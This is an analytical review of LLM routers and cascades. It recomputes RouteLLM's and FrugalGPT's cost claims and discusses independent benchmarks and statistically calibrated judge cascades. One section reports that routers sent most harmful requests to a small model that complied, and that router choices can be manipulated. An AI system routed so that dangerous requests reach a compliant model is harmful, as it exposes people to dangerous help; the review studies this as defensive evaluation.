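The table also favours the routers because it shows the best of four, picked after testing, while an operator has to choose one beforehand. Matrix factorisation won on MT Bench with the GPT-4 labels, but on GSM8K it needed 72.6% of calls to recover 80% of the gap, where the causal LLM needed 63.3%. Ong and colleagues say that performance can vary widely between routers "without a clear explanation".

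Ong and colleagues put GPT-4's score on MMLU at 81% and the halfway point between GPT-4 and Mixtral at 75%, which implies that Mixtral scored about 69%. A perfect router, which knew in advance where GPT-4 would be right and Mixtral wrong, could reach 75% by sending 6% of the questions to GPT-4. The best real router needed to send 35% and random routing 50%, so the best router achieved only about a third of the possible reduction in GPT-4 calls.

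### What "3.66 times" and "95%" mean

RouteLLM's best-known result is a 3.66-fold cost saving on MT Bench at 95% of GPT-4's quality. This saving is relative to random routing, as the paper's text explains, although the caption describes it as a saving over GPT-4. Random routing sends 49.03% of calls to GPT-4 to reach that quality, while the router sends 13.40%, which gives the ratio of 3.66.

Most operators would want to know the saving compared with using GPT-4 for everything. The paper's own prices are enough to work it out. Ong and colleagues estimate $24.7 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral, based on an average prompt of 95 tokens and an average answer of 264. If a share p of the queries goes to GPT-4, and both models' answers are equally long, the bill as a fraction of the GPT-4-only bill is

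p + (1 − p) × 0.24 / 24.7

For p = 0.134 this comes to 0.142, a saving of about 7 times.

| Test | Gap recovered | Saving over random routing (reported) | Saving over GPT-4 alone (recomputed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT Bench | 50% | 3.66 times | 7.0 times |
| MT Bench | 80% | 2.49 times | 3.1 times |
| MMLU | 50% | 1.41 times | 2.8 times |
| MMLU | 80% | 1.14 times | 1.4 times |
| GSM8K | 50% | 1.49 times | 2.9 times |
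| GSM8K | 80% | 1.27 times | 1.6 times |

So the headline understates the saving, but its quality figure makes the router look better than it is. GPT-4 scores 9.3 on MT Bench, and "95% of GPT-4 quality" is a score of 8.8, which the paper gives as the halfway point between Mixtral and GPT-4. Mixtral alone must therefore score about 8.3, which matches the score Jiang and colleagues report. This is already 89% of GPT-4's score, at about a hundredth of the price. Sending each query to either model at random, with equal probability, would also reach 95% and would halve the bill.

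In their July 2024 announcement, Ong and colleagues instead compared costs with using GPT-4 alone, and reported savings of more than 85% on MT Bench, 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K, each at 95% of GPT-4's score. This is the useful baseline, but reaching 95% means closing half of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 on MT Bench, about two thirds on MMLU and about four fifths on GSM8K. The share is largest on GSM8K because Mixtral is much further behind GPT-4 on maths.

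Reporting quality as a percentage of GPT-4's score also obscures how much errors increase. At the halfway point on MMLU, which Ong and colleagues label 92% of GPT-4's quality, wrong answers rise from 19 to 25 per hundred, or by about a third. On GSM8K they rise from 14 to 25. In the abstract, Ong and colleagues promise to cut costs by more than half "without sacrificing response quality". But on MMLU, the router in the announcement still sent 54% of queries to GPT-4 to recover two thirds of GPT-4's advantage, so halving costs means giving up more than a third of it.

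### A vote is not a mark for correctness

A preference vote records which of two answers a visitor liked better. Such votes are cheap and plentiful, but they are a flawed guide to correctness, most clearly when both models are wrong. The Arena has a button for two bad answers, but RouteLLM's labels allow only a win for the large model, a win for the small one, or a tie. Two bad answers presumably count as a tie, which trains the router to treat the large model as not worth its price. This is a sensible way to save money, but the user still gets a wrong answer. The labels from the MMLU questions have the same gap, since a question that both models answer wrongly gets the same label as one that both answer correctly. In a system with human reviewers, the questions that both models get wrong should go to a person, but a router can't learn to identify them from these labels.

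Voters also miss mistakes. When Chiang and colleagues had experts check a sample of votes, the experts agreed with the crowd 72–83% of the time and with each other about 79–90% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap of 5 to 10 points mostly to voters who slipped up or overlooked factual errors, and most of the remaining disagreement to prompts with no single right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not notice a wrong one. Each vote also counts the same, whether the losing answer was slightly dull or would have seriously harmed the reader.

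When a request is harmful, a vote can favor the worse response, because a visitor who wants instructions for something dangerous may well prefer the model that provides them to the one that refuses. Moderation software flagged about 3% of Arena requests as unsafe.

Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, argues that they have risen over time, so an answer that tied in 2023 might lose today.

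GPT-4's labels are more uniform, but they also combine several qualities into one number. Almahairi's grading prompt covers helpfulness, relevance, factual accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. GPT-4's grades also don't always match the public's preferences. On the December 2023 leaderboard, Arena visitors rated Claude 1 above Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.0 above Claude 2.1, while GPT-4's MT Bench grades put the three in the opposite order. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT Bench, tested AI judges by how often they agreed with human voters, so its evidence for trusting them also rests on preferences. In RouteLLM's most successful experiment, GPT-4 supplied most of the training labels and also graded the test, so the routers may partly have learned which queries GPT-4 grades generously.

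Even with better labels, the router would choose a model without access to its answer. The released training data contains both models' answers, but Almahairi trains the router only on the query and the score, because no answer will exist yet when the router is used. In Almahairi's demonstration, the router gives a 97% chance that Mixtral would earn four or five stars for its answer to a query about the challenges Franklin Roosevelt faced in office. That estimate is a forecast about questions of this kind. If Mixtral's answer then included an invented event, the router could not detect it, whereas FrugalGPT's scorer would at least evaluate the answer before accepting it. An operator worried about errors can only lower the threshold, and at zero every query goes to GPT-4, which still gets 19% of MMLU questions wrong.

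## Independent retests on newer models and on harmful requests

Chen and colleagues tested their own system, FrugalGPT, only against baselines they had picked, and Ong and colleagues did the same with RouteLLM. In 2026, other groups ran both systems on newer models under common rules and found smaller savings than the original papers had reported. Researchers have also started to measure how routers handle harmful requests, which neither paper tested.

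### Routers against GPT-5

A group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released *LLMRouterBench* in January 2026. It contains about 390,000 scored answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. Twenty of the models are small, open and similar in size. The other 13 are flagship models from 2025 with very different prices, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group tested these 13 on ten datasets, ranging from competition mathematics to fixing software bugs. Routers that needed training learned from 70% of the questions and were tested on the other 30%, over five random splits.

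FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and HybridLLM (a router that predicts how hard a query is) could choose between only two models, GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-235B, whose output tokens cost 6% as much as GPT-5's. Avengers-Pro could choose from all 13 models. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity, finds the group closest to each new query, and picks the model that did best on that group, weighing accuracy against cost. The router from OpenRouter, a commercial service, chooses from its own list of models, which includes GPT-5.

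| System | Average accuracy | Cost of the test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| Avengers-Pro, ignoring cost | 68.6% | $132.98 |
| Avengers-Pro, near GPT-5's accuracy | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $18.65 |
| OpenRouter (nine datasets) | 49.7% | $82.31 |
| Perfect router | 85.7% | $23.04 |

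(The paper labels these costs as dollars per million tokens, but they must be total dollars. On the full set of questions, the 13 models' costs add up to $2,272, which matches the reported bill of $2,772 after subtracting about $500 for AI grading.)

The paper's reported gain of up to 4% over GPT-5 is relative, and amounts to 2.6 percentage points. All of it comes from three datasets. Avengers-Pro raised accuracy on software repair from 16.7% to 35.2%, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solve about twice as many of those tasks as GPT-5. Accuracy also rose from 48.5% to 57.6% on short factual questions, and from 69.9% to 75.9% on open-ended requests graded by another AI model. The router was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 on the other seven datasets.

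An operator could get most of this without a trained router. Sending all the queries in each dataset to the model that does best on that dataset scores 69.2%, more than any router achieved. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a similar result for 14 models and 294 queries. A perfect router got 31 more queries right than the best single model, and a lookup table that assigned one model to each of seven task types recovered 19 of those 31. Both figures overstate how well this approach works, because the models were chosen using the test results.

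The paper's other headline figure is a cost saving of up to 31.7% at GPT-5's accuracy. The group tried 101 settings of Avengers-Pro and reported the cheapest one that still matched GPT-5 on the test questions. An operator has to pick the setting beforehand, and a slightly cheaper one falls below GPT-5's accuracy. Largely the same researchers built Avengers-Pro and the benchmark, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of Avengers-Pro.

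RouteLLM was 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-5 and cost 11% less. Its gains came from the factual questions and the open-ended requests, where Qwen3-235B is better than GPT-5. On the other eight datasets, it sent nearly every query to GPT-5, so its accuracy was almost identical. The group had trained it on questions from the same datasets as the test, so this result is weak evidence of how a router trained on Arena votes would perform.

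The FrugalGPT cascade cost less than half as much as GPT-5 but was six points less accurate. Sending a random 44% of the questions to GPT-5 and the rest to Qwen3-235B would have cost the same and scored about 60.2%, slightly more than the cascade. Over 60% of the cascade's spending went on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Qwen3-235B gets only 9.5% of these right, so it made sense to escalate them to GPT-5, but GPT-5 gets only 26.6% right.

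Elsewhere the cascade accepted many wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it cost 29 cents to run, while GPT-5 alone would have cost $2.30, so it probably escalated only a small share of the questions. It got 40% of all the questions wrong, compared with 16% for GPT-5, and most of its errors were presumably answers it had accepted instead of escalating.

HybridLLM was even cheaper, but only 1.8 points more accurate than Qwen3-235B alone. Neither HybridLLM nor FrugalGPT reached GPT-5's accuracy, so the benchmark records no saving at equal accuracy for either. But the benchmark reports only one setting for each, and a stricter threshold might have matched GPT-5's accuracy at a higher cost.

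OpenRouter's router did worst, scoring 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms. Its average excludes one dataset that needed a feature the router lacked, but the gap is still 24.2% when both are scored on the other nine. Qwen3-235B alone would have scored 57.6% on those nine for about $3, while the router scored 49.7% for $82. The router could not choose Qwen3-235B, but it could have sent every query to GPT-5.

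### The distance to a perfect router

A perfect router sends every query to the cheapest model that answers it correctly. On the ten datasets, it would beat GPT-5 by nearly 20 points at less than a fifth of the cost. Much of this gap can't be closed, though papers on routing often present it as room for improvement.

Part of the perfect router's score on GPQA is luck. Each question has four options, so if 13 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)^13, or 97.6%, of the questions, and the perfect router would score 97.6%. Its actual score is 97.0%. The real models do far better than guessing, so luck can't explain the whole score, but multiple-choice questions clearly make a perfect router look better. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026; a different Chen from FrugalGPT's) asked the GPQA questions without the options, and all the models failed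 on the same 12.7% of them.

A router also lacks the information that a perfect router uses. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities. If R_m is 1 when model m answers correctly, and z is whatever the router can see before any model answers, they are:

best single model = max_m P(R_m = 1)

best possible router = E[ max_m P(R_m = 1 | z) ]

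perfect router = P(R_m = 1 for at least one m)

Each is at least as large as the one above it. Suppose a group of questions all look alike to the router, and three models answer them correctly 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, independently of one another. The best possible router with that information always picks the first model and scores 60%. A perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 88%. More training can't close this 28-point gap unless the router also gets more information.

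Shihab and colleagues tested routing among eight small open models on four benchmarks. A perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 10 to 31 points. The best real router achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain, or less than three points on every benchmark. With only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, a stricter analysis of three of the routers could not rule out a true gain of zero.

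Most of the loss comes from questions that few models get right. *LLMRouterBench* found 410 test questions, 12% of the total, that at most three models in its pool of 20 small models answered correctly. On these questions, two of the leading routers picked a model with the right answer only about 24% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Routing Plateau*. They argue that routers mostly learn how strong each model is overall, so a router still picks a strong model when only a generally weaker one happens to be right. They compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of each other on average, and even the best configurations trailed a perfect router by 10.6 to 29.4 points. One of the leading methods just looks up the most similar training questions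 and picks the model that did best on them.

Ten times as much data, larger text encoders and more thorough fine-tuning together improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues also checked whether chance variation in the models' answers had created the gap. When they had each model answer ten times and counted it as right only if most of its answers were, the perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. They suggest letting the router see part of a model's answer before it decides, which would make it more like a cascade.

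Neither a router nor a cascade can help with a query that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such queries, a system that returns one of the models' answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. Its gain over the best single model is then at most

P(best single model is wrong) − β

Chen measured β for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A cascade of any number of these models would still get those 17 problems wrong, so only a person or some other outside check could catch the errors.

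On an easier mix of questions, with 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. None of the four routers Chen tried gained more than a tenth of that 4.4-point difference. One of them, GPT-5 mini, received a summary of every model's strengths with each query, and it sent every query to the best single model.

### Always picking the mid-priced model

GPT-5 is an expensive baseline, but Kumar and Saminathan (2026) also compared routers with cheaper fixed choices in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*. They ran four open-source routers on 290 tasks from four benchmarks, which cover general questions (RouterBench), single function calls (BFCL), customer-service conversations (τ²-bench) and web browsing (WebArena). The routers chose among GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, except on RouterBench, which supplies logged answers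 from older models.

| Policy | General questions | Function calls | Customer service | Web browsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurelio Semantic Router | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 22.0% |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 40.0% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 15.0% |
| RouteLLM | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| LiteLLM Router | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
| Always the cheapest model | 30.0% | 83.3% | 54.3% | 11.0% |
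| Always the mid-priced model | 68.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| Always the dearest model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |

Aurelio, the leading router overall, scored the same as always using the mid-priced model on three benchmarks and within 0.3 points of it on the fourth. It picked that model for every task on the first three and for 97% of tasks on the fourth. Aurelio compares each query with a few sample phrases and uses a preset model if none match. Kumar and Saminathan had supplied three phrases per price level and chosen the mid-priced model as the preset. On function calls and web browsing, no query matched a phrase. With a fuller set of phrases, Aurelio might have spread queries across the models, so this result applies only to the configuration they tested.

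In Kumar and Saminathan's test, RouteLLM sent every task to the cheapest model. They had left its threshold at the software's default, though LMSYS advises operators to set it using a sample of their own traffic. An operator could easily make the same mistake and would see little sign of it in the router's output. The router's average confidence was 0.78, even though the system succeeded half as often on web browsing as the mid-priced model would have.

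Only vLLM's router varied its choices much. To test whether it gave the right tasks to the right models, Kumar and Saminathan kept its mix of models but shuffled which model got each task. On general questions the router scored 40.0%, compared with an average of 39.0% after shuffling. It was also slightly ahead on customer service (73.0% vs. 71.1%) and web browsing (15.0% vs. 14.7%), but behind on function calls (77.2% vs. 82.4%). None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 30 to 100 tasks per benchmark, the study could easily miss a benefit of a few points. It could rule out a difference of more than five points only on web browsing.

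Shuffling serves the same purpose here as random routing did in RouteLLM's own tests. Kumar and Saminathan did not test a cascade that checks the answers, so their results don't apply to systems like FrugalGPT.

### Where harmful requests go

Models should usually refuse requests for help with something dangerous, but some refuse much more readily than others. A router that saves money by choosing a model that refuses less readily can therefore do harm, even if its accuracy on exam questions is excellent.

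In 2025, Kassem and colleagues tested three of RouteLLM's routers, with GPT-4o as the large model and, for harmful requests, Mistral 7B as the small one. They first tried easy questions. The matrix-factorisation router, which LMSYS recommends, sent GPT-4o all of a set of one-step arithmetic problems and 99.8% of LeetCode's easy programming exercises, although they had chosen both sets as questions a small model could handle. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT Bench maths questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to zero. The router was evidently responding to the topic, so the questions switched models almost all at once.

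They then gave the routers 50 harmful requests. The matrix-factorisation router sent 4% of them to GPT-4o, the BERT classifier 8%, and the causal LLM classifier 48%. Random routing would send about half. GPT-4o refused all the requests when they were worded plainly, and Mistral 7B complied with all of them. So a service using the recommended matrix-factorisation router would have complied with about 48 of the 50, compared with about 25 under random routing.

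The routers' training may explain this. For 45 of the 48 requests that went to Mistral, Kassem and colleagues found very similar examples in the training data, and they suggest that the router learned its behaviour from that data. This would fit with voters preferring the model that complies. But Kassem and colleagues also say that the training labels for harmful requests mostly favour the large model, so the cause remains unclear.

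One commercial router from Amazon Bedrock sent 69.3% of the harmful requests to its larger Llama model, while another sent 10% to the larger of two Claude models. The second figure is not necessarily worse, since the smaller Claude model may refuse just as reliably, but the paper doesn't report how often it refused. The sample is also small and the models are old. Still, an operator who tunes a router on ordinary questions would have to test it on harmful ones to find out where they go. People can also manipulate a router's choice, so routing is a poor safeguard on its own.

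### The best single model, chosen in hindsight

RouteLLM's routers learned from judgements of overall quality, but a router could instead learn which model is least likely to respond harmfully. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, built routers of this kind from published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. Two AI judges had graded the responses, and a response counted as harmful if either judge marked it as harmful. For each model, a simple predictor uses the wording of a request to estimate how likely the model is to respond harmfully.

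The obvious alternative to routing is to use one safe model for every request. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the router with two such models. The first gave the fewest harmful responses on past requests, so an operator could have chosen it. The second gave the fewest on the test itself, which makes it harder to beat, but no operator could have chosen it without the test results. They divided the requests into seven categories and tested the router only on categories held out of its training. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful.

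| Models available | Best single model, chosen in hindsight | Best single model, chosen on training data | Router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does 3.6 to 8.2 points worse than the model chosen in hindsight, but 0.7 to 3.1 points better than the model chosen on training data. The 0.0% is a generous figure for a "single" model because Bhatti and Vaddina made the hindsight choice separately for each of five test sets, so the model could change from one set to the next. Over all 393 requests, the safest of the 44 models responded harmfully to 3.3%.

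The router's small lead does not mean that it matched requests to models well. For a request x, it gives each model i the score

s_i(x) = λ p_i(x) + (1 − λ) p̄_i

and picks the model with the lowest score. Here p_i(x) is the predicted chance that model i responds harmfully to this request, and p̄_i is the average of those predictions over all requests. With λ = 1 the router judges every request separately. With λ = 0 the request makes no difference, and one model gets everything. Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data decide, and with three or more models it chose λ = 0 every time.

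The router had effectively become another way of choosing a single model. With two to five models available, it usually chose the one an operator would have picked from the training data, and the median difference between the two approaches was zero. The router did better on average because, in a minority of cases, it chose a different model that turned out to be safer.

Routing worked much better on familiar kinds of request. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router beat the model chosen in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The AUROC of its harm predictions was 0.86, compared with 0.65 on unseen categories. Such a router could benefit a service that receives only familiar kinds of harmful request, but an operator can hardly rely on those kinds staying the same.

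*LLMRouterBench* also picks its best single model in hindsight, which might have made the comparison unfair to the several routers that fail to beat that model. Bhatti and Vaddina checked this on the benchmark's released results for the 20 small models and found that the hindsight choice made no difference, even when they held out whole datasets. The comparison with GPT-5 is probably sound too. GPT-5 leads the next-best flagship model by five points on average, so an operator who saw only the training questions would very likely have chosen it as well.

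The size of the hindsight effect on harmful requests is less certain. It was large in only one of the seven collections of safety tests that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, and three of the seven met the criterion they had set in advance. It also depends on which judges are counted. With all 44 models available, hindsight added 11.3 points when either judge's mark counted, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone.

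Of the 44 models, the one that did the least harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, so using it for every query would have left some people's ordinary questions unanswered.

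## AI judges that escalate when unsure, with a statistical guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets an operator limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A statistical procedure then uses human-labelled cases to set a cascade's thresholds according to that limit. FrugalGPT works to a budget, and RouteLLM's users choose how many queries go to the large model, but neither lets an operator limit the error rate among accepted answers.

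Their cascade judges responses instead of answering users' questions. Given a request and two responses, a model says which one people would prefer. Developers use such judges to compare versions of a chatbot, because they can't pay people to read a million pairs of responses. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below the threshold for its stage, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then, by the same rule, to GPT-4 Turbo ("GPT-4" below). If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the cascade abstains. An accepted error here is a verdict that the cascade accepts although most human annotators preferred the other response.

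### Simulating several annotators

Jung and colleagues first tried two common confidence scores: the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict, and the number it gives when asked how confident it is. Neither worked well. The table shows each score's AUROC on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, where a verdict counts as right if it matches the human majority.

| Judge | Own probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
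| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.581 | 0.505 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |

A cascade that used Mistral-7B's own probability to decide when to escalate would have kept slightly more wrong verdicts than one that escalated at random. The probability was also far too high, differing from the judge's actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

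The last column is the paper's own method. The same model judges each pair several times, and each time the prompt contains a few examples of one annotator's past choices. The confidence score is the average probability for the favoured text:

confidence(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ_j P(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Here x is the pair of texts, y is a possible verdict and N is the number of simulated annotators. There are usually five annotators, each with five examples. If the five runs give text A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is only 0.65, and the judge probably escalates the pair.

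It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the real annotators' preferences. As a control, Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same examples with randomly assigned choices. On AlpacaEval the AUROC was still 0.705, so most of the improvement there had another source, perhaps averaging several runs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the random choices barely raised AUROC (0.734, compared with 0.731 for GPT-4's own probability), while the real ones raised it to 0.755.

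### From 500 labelled cases to a threshold

The operator chooses two numbers. The first, α, is the largest acceptable share of disagreements with people among the cases that the cascade answers. The second, δ, is the acceptable risk that the procedure fails to deliver this. In the main experiment both are 10%. For a single judge, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect human preferences for 500 cases and run the judge on the same cases.
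2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the n cases that clear it and the k cases among them where the judge disagrees with people.
3. Work out how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given k disagreements in n cases.
4. If that upper bound is at most α, lower the threshold slightly and test again. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

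The upper bound in step 3 is exact:

upper bound = the largest R for which P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if each has a probability R of being one.

Suppose 200 cases clear a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. If the true rate were 10%, there would be 12 or fewer disagreements only 3.2% of the time. That is less than δ, so the procedure rules out a rate that high. The upper bound on the true rate is 8.8%, and the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5%, which is still under the 10% limit. But a true rate of 10% would produce 15 or fewer disagreements about 14% of the time, which is too often to rule it out. The upper bound is now 10.5%, and the threshold fails. The threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements.

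A sample of fewer than 22 accepted cases can't pass, because the upper bound on the disagreement rate is above 10% even if the judge agrees with people every time.

The order of the tests matters because an operator who tried every threshold and kept the most attractive one would have many chances to pick one that passed by luck. Under this procedure, the search can end at a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold it tests passes by luck, which happens with probability at most δ.

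For the cascade, Jung and colleagues divide δ among the three judges, giving each a 3.3% risk of failure, and calibrate each judge on the cases that earlier judges left undecided. Twelve disagreements in 200 now only just pass, since 3.2% is below 3.3%. In return, the limit applies to each judge separately, so unlike in FrugalGPT, a low disagreement rate at the GPT-4 stage cannot offset a high one at the Mistral stage.

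### A thousand runs on summaries

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on TL;DR with a target of 90% agreement. They ran the experiment 1,000 times, each with a different random set of 500 calibration cases, and counted how often agreement on the remaining cases reached the target.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
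| Cascade, thresholds of 0.9 taken at face value | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The method in the fourth row uses the same kind of labelled sample, but picks the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement rate is under 10%. It missed the target more than half the time. The binomial bound nearly doubled the success rate, and the cascade that used it had coverage only two percentage points lower. An operator who has already paid for 500 labels therefore has little reason to leave out the bound.

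The guarantee can also raise API costs. Mistral and GPT-3.5 gave 56.5% of the verdicts that stood, but about 69% of all pairs reached GPT-4, including every case the cascade left open, and each needed five runs there. Jung and colleagues report API costs for ChatArena, a sample of conversations from Chatbot Arena. At a target of 85%, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 66% as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. At a target of 80%, slightly above what GPT-4 achieves alone, the one-annotator cascade cost 21.5% as much and covered 77.6% of the cases.

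### What the guarantee covers

For the summaries, the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration cases, the cascade disagrees with the human majority on at most 10% of the cases it answers. This assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

For every 1,000 pairs of summaries, the cascade answers about 557, and the guarantee allows up to 56 of those verdicts to be wrong. It does not cover the other 443. Human reviewers could judge those, but Jung and colleagues did not test this. People find such cases difficult too, so one reviewer's opinion would often not settle them. When three to five annotators judged each of 600 ChatArena pairs, the majority view had an average of 90.2% support on the pairs that the cascade answered and 81.5% on those it left open.

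Later work leaves the same gap. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether an answer is correct, searches the web if unsure, and flags the case for human review if still unsure. The error limit again covers only the cases the judge answers. According to a footnote, the experiments included no human review and excluded the flagged cases.

The limit also applies to the average error rate, so the judge can meet it even if all its errors fall on one rare kind of case, as in Elbakoury and colleagues' example of drug interactions. The calibration set would do little to reveal this, because if one case in a hundred were of that kind, the 500 labelled cases would include only about five. Even if the judge got all five right, the same binomial bound would allow a true error rate of up to 37% on such cases. An operator who needs a limit for a rare and serious kind of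 error has to collect labels for that kind specifically.

As with RouteLLM's votes, agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" is. The first answer is "A great electrical engineer". The second is longer, but wrongly calls Tesla "she" and credits him with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B and every annotator preferred the second answer, so the case counts as a success. On ChatArena, the calibration data contain only one person's vote for each pair, so the guarantee covers agreement with a single voter.

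Jung and colleagues ran one test of distribution shift, calibrating the cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and testing it on answers from another. It still met every target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. The result is useful to a developer who wants to judge a new model. But both groups of answers came from the same website, with the same kinds of users and questions, so the test doesn't cover a new language or subject, or text written to fool the judge.

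### When higher confidence doesn't mean fewer errors

Searching from the strictest threshold down makes sense if higher confidence means less disagreement with people. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, added 500 AlpacaEval examples to the original data and found that agreement with people did not always rise with GPT-4's confidence, even with simulated annotators. To address this, they trained a small neural network to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them.

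The problem grows when the judge has to pick the best of many texts, because it must spread its probability over all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 20 thresholds two at a time and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. A random order would give 50%. With Llama-3-8B judging Chatbot Arena answers, the figure was 24% for five candidate texts and 46% for twenty. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger judge, it was 12% and 33%. In their solution, the judge first draws up a shortlist that contains the human favourite with a set probability, then chooses from it only if confident. The two probabilities multiply, so 90% for the shortlist and 90% for the final choice guarantee only 81% agreement.

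The original guarantee holds even without a reliable ordering if the operator fixes the list of thresholds in advance, because each threshold has to pass its own test and the search ends at the first failure. Both papers nonetheless treat a reliable ordering as an assumption behind the guarantee. A poor ordering mainly reduces coverage, because a cluster of wrong verdicts among the most confident ones may stop the search before it reaches lower thresholds that would have passed.

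### Judges that return only a probability

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe introduced JEV, a model that reads a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Other developers soon released similar models. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe the typical use of these models as a "decision gate", where software acts on the model's choice without human review, for example by paying or rejecting an invoice. Such a model suits the first stage of a cascade because it is very cheap to run and its output is already a confidence score.

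*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026; a different Li from the shortlist paper's) paired JEV with GPT-6 Astra. Per 1,000 judgments, JEV cost 4.4 cents and GPT-6 cost $12.18. JEV judged each pair of texts in both orders, and GPT-6 decided instead if JEV's average probability for the favoured text was below 0.9. The researchers fixed this threshold on 96 pairs before testing the cascade on 1,610 others. They later ran a live test on two new sets of pairs on which JEV is weak, with a new threshold for each set.

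| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee, relative to GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade's 0.9-point lead over GPT-6 comes entirely from RewardBench, a mix of chat, safety and reasoning questions whose labels aren't fully reliable. JEV and GPT-6 are equally accurate by those labels, but GPT-6 came out three points ahead when a member of the team judged a sample of the disputed cases without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Label errors may therefore explain part of the cascade's lead. The cost saving is more certain, but it shrinks as the questions get harder for JEV. On JudgeBench, which tests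 whether an answer is objectively correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the cascade saved only a third of GPT-6's fee.

The experiments also show that the threshold needs a safety margin. Li and colleagues simulated an operator who labels some pairs and picks the most lenient threshold that appears to score no more than two points below GPT-6. The chosen threshold exceeded that loss in 40–50% of trials, however many labels the operator had. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, about 100 labels reduced the failures to about 5%. Setting separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced them to under 1%. Unlike the limit in *Trust or Escalate*, this rule only compares the cascade with GPT-6. The rule worked as intended in the live test, but both the cascade and GPT-6 were still wrong on nearly one pair in ten.

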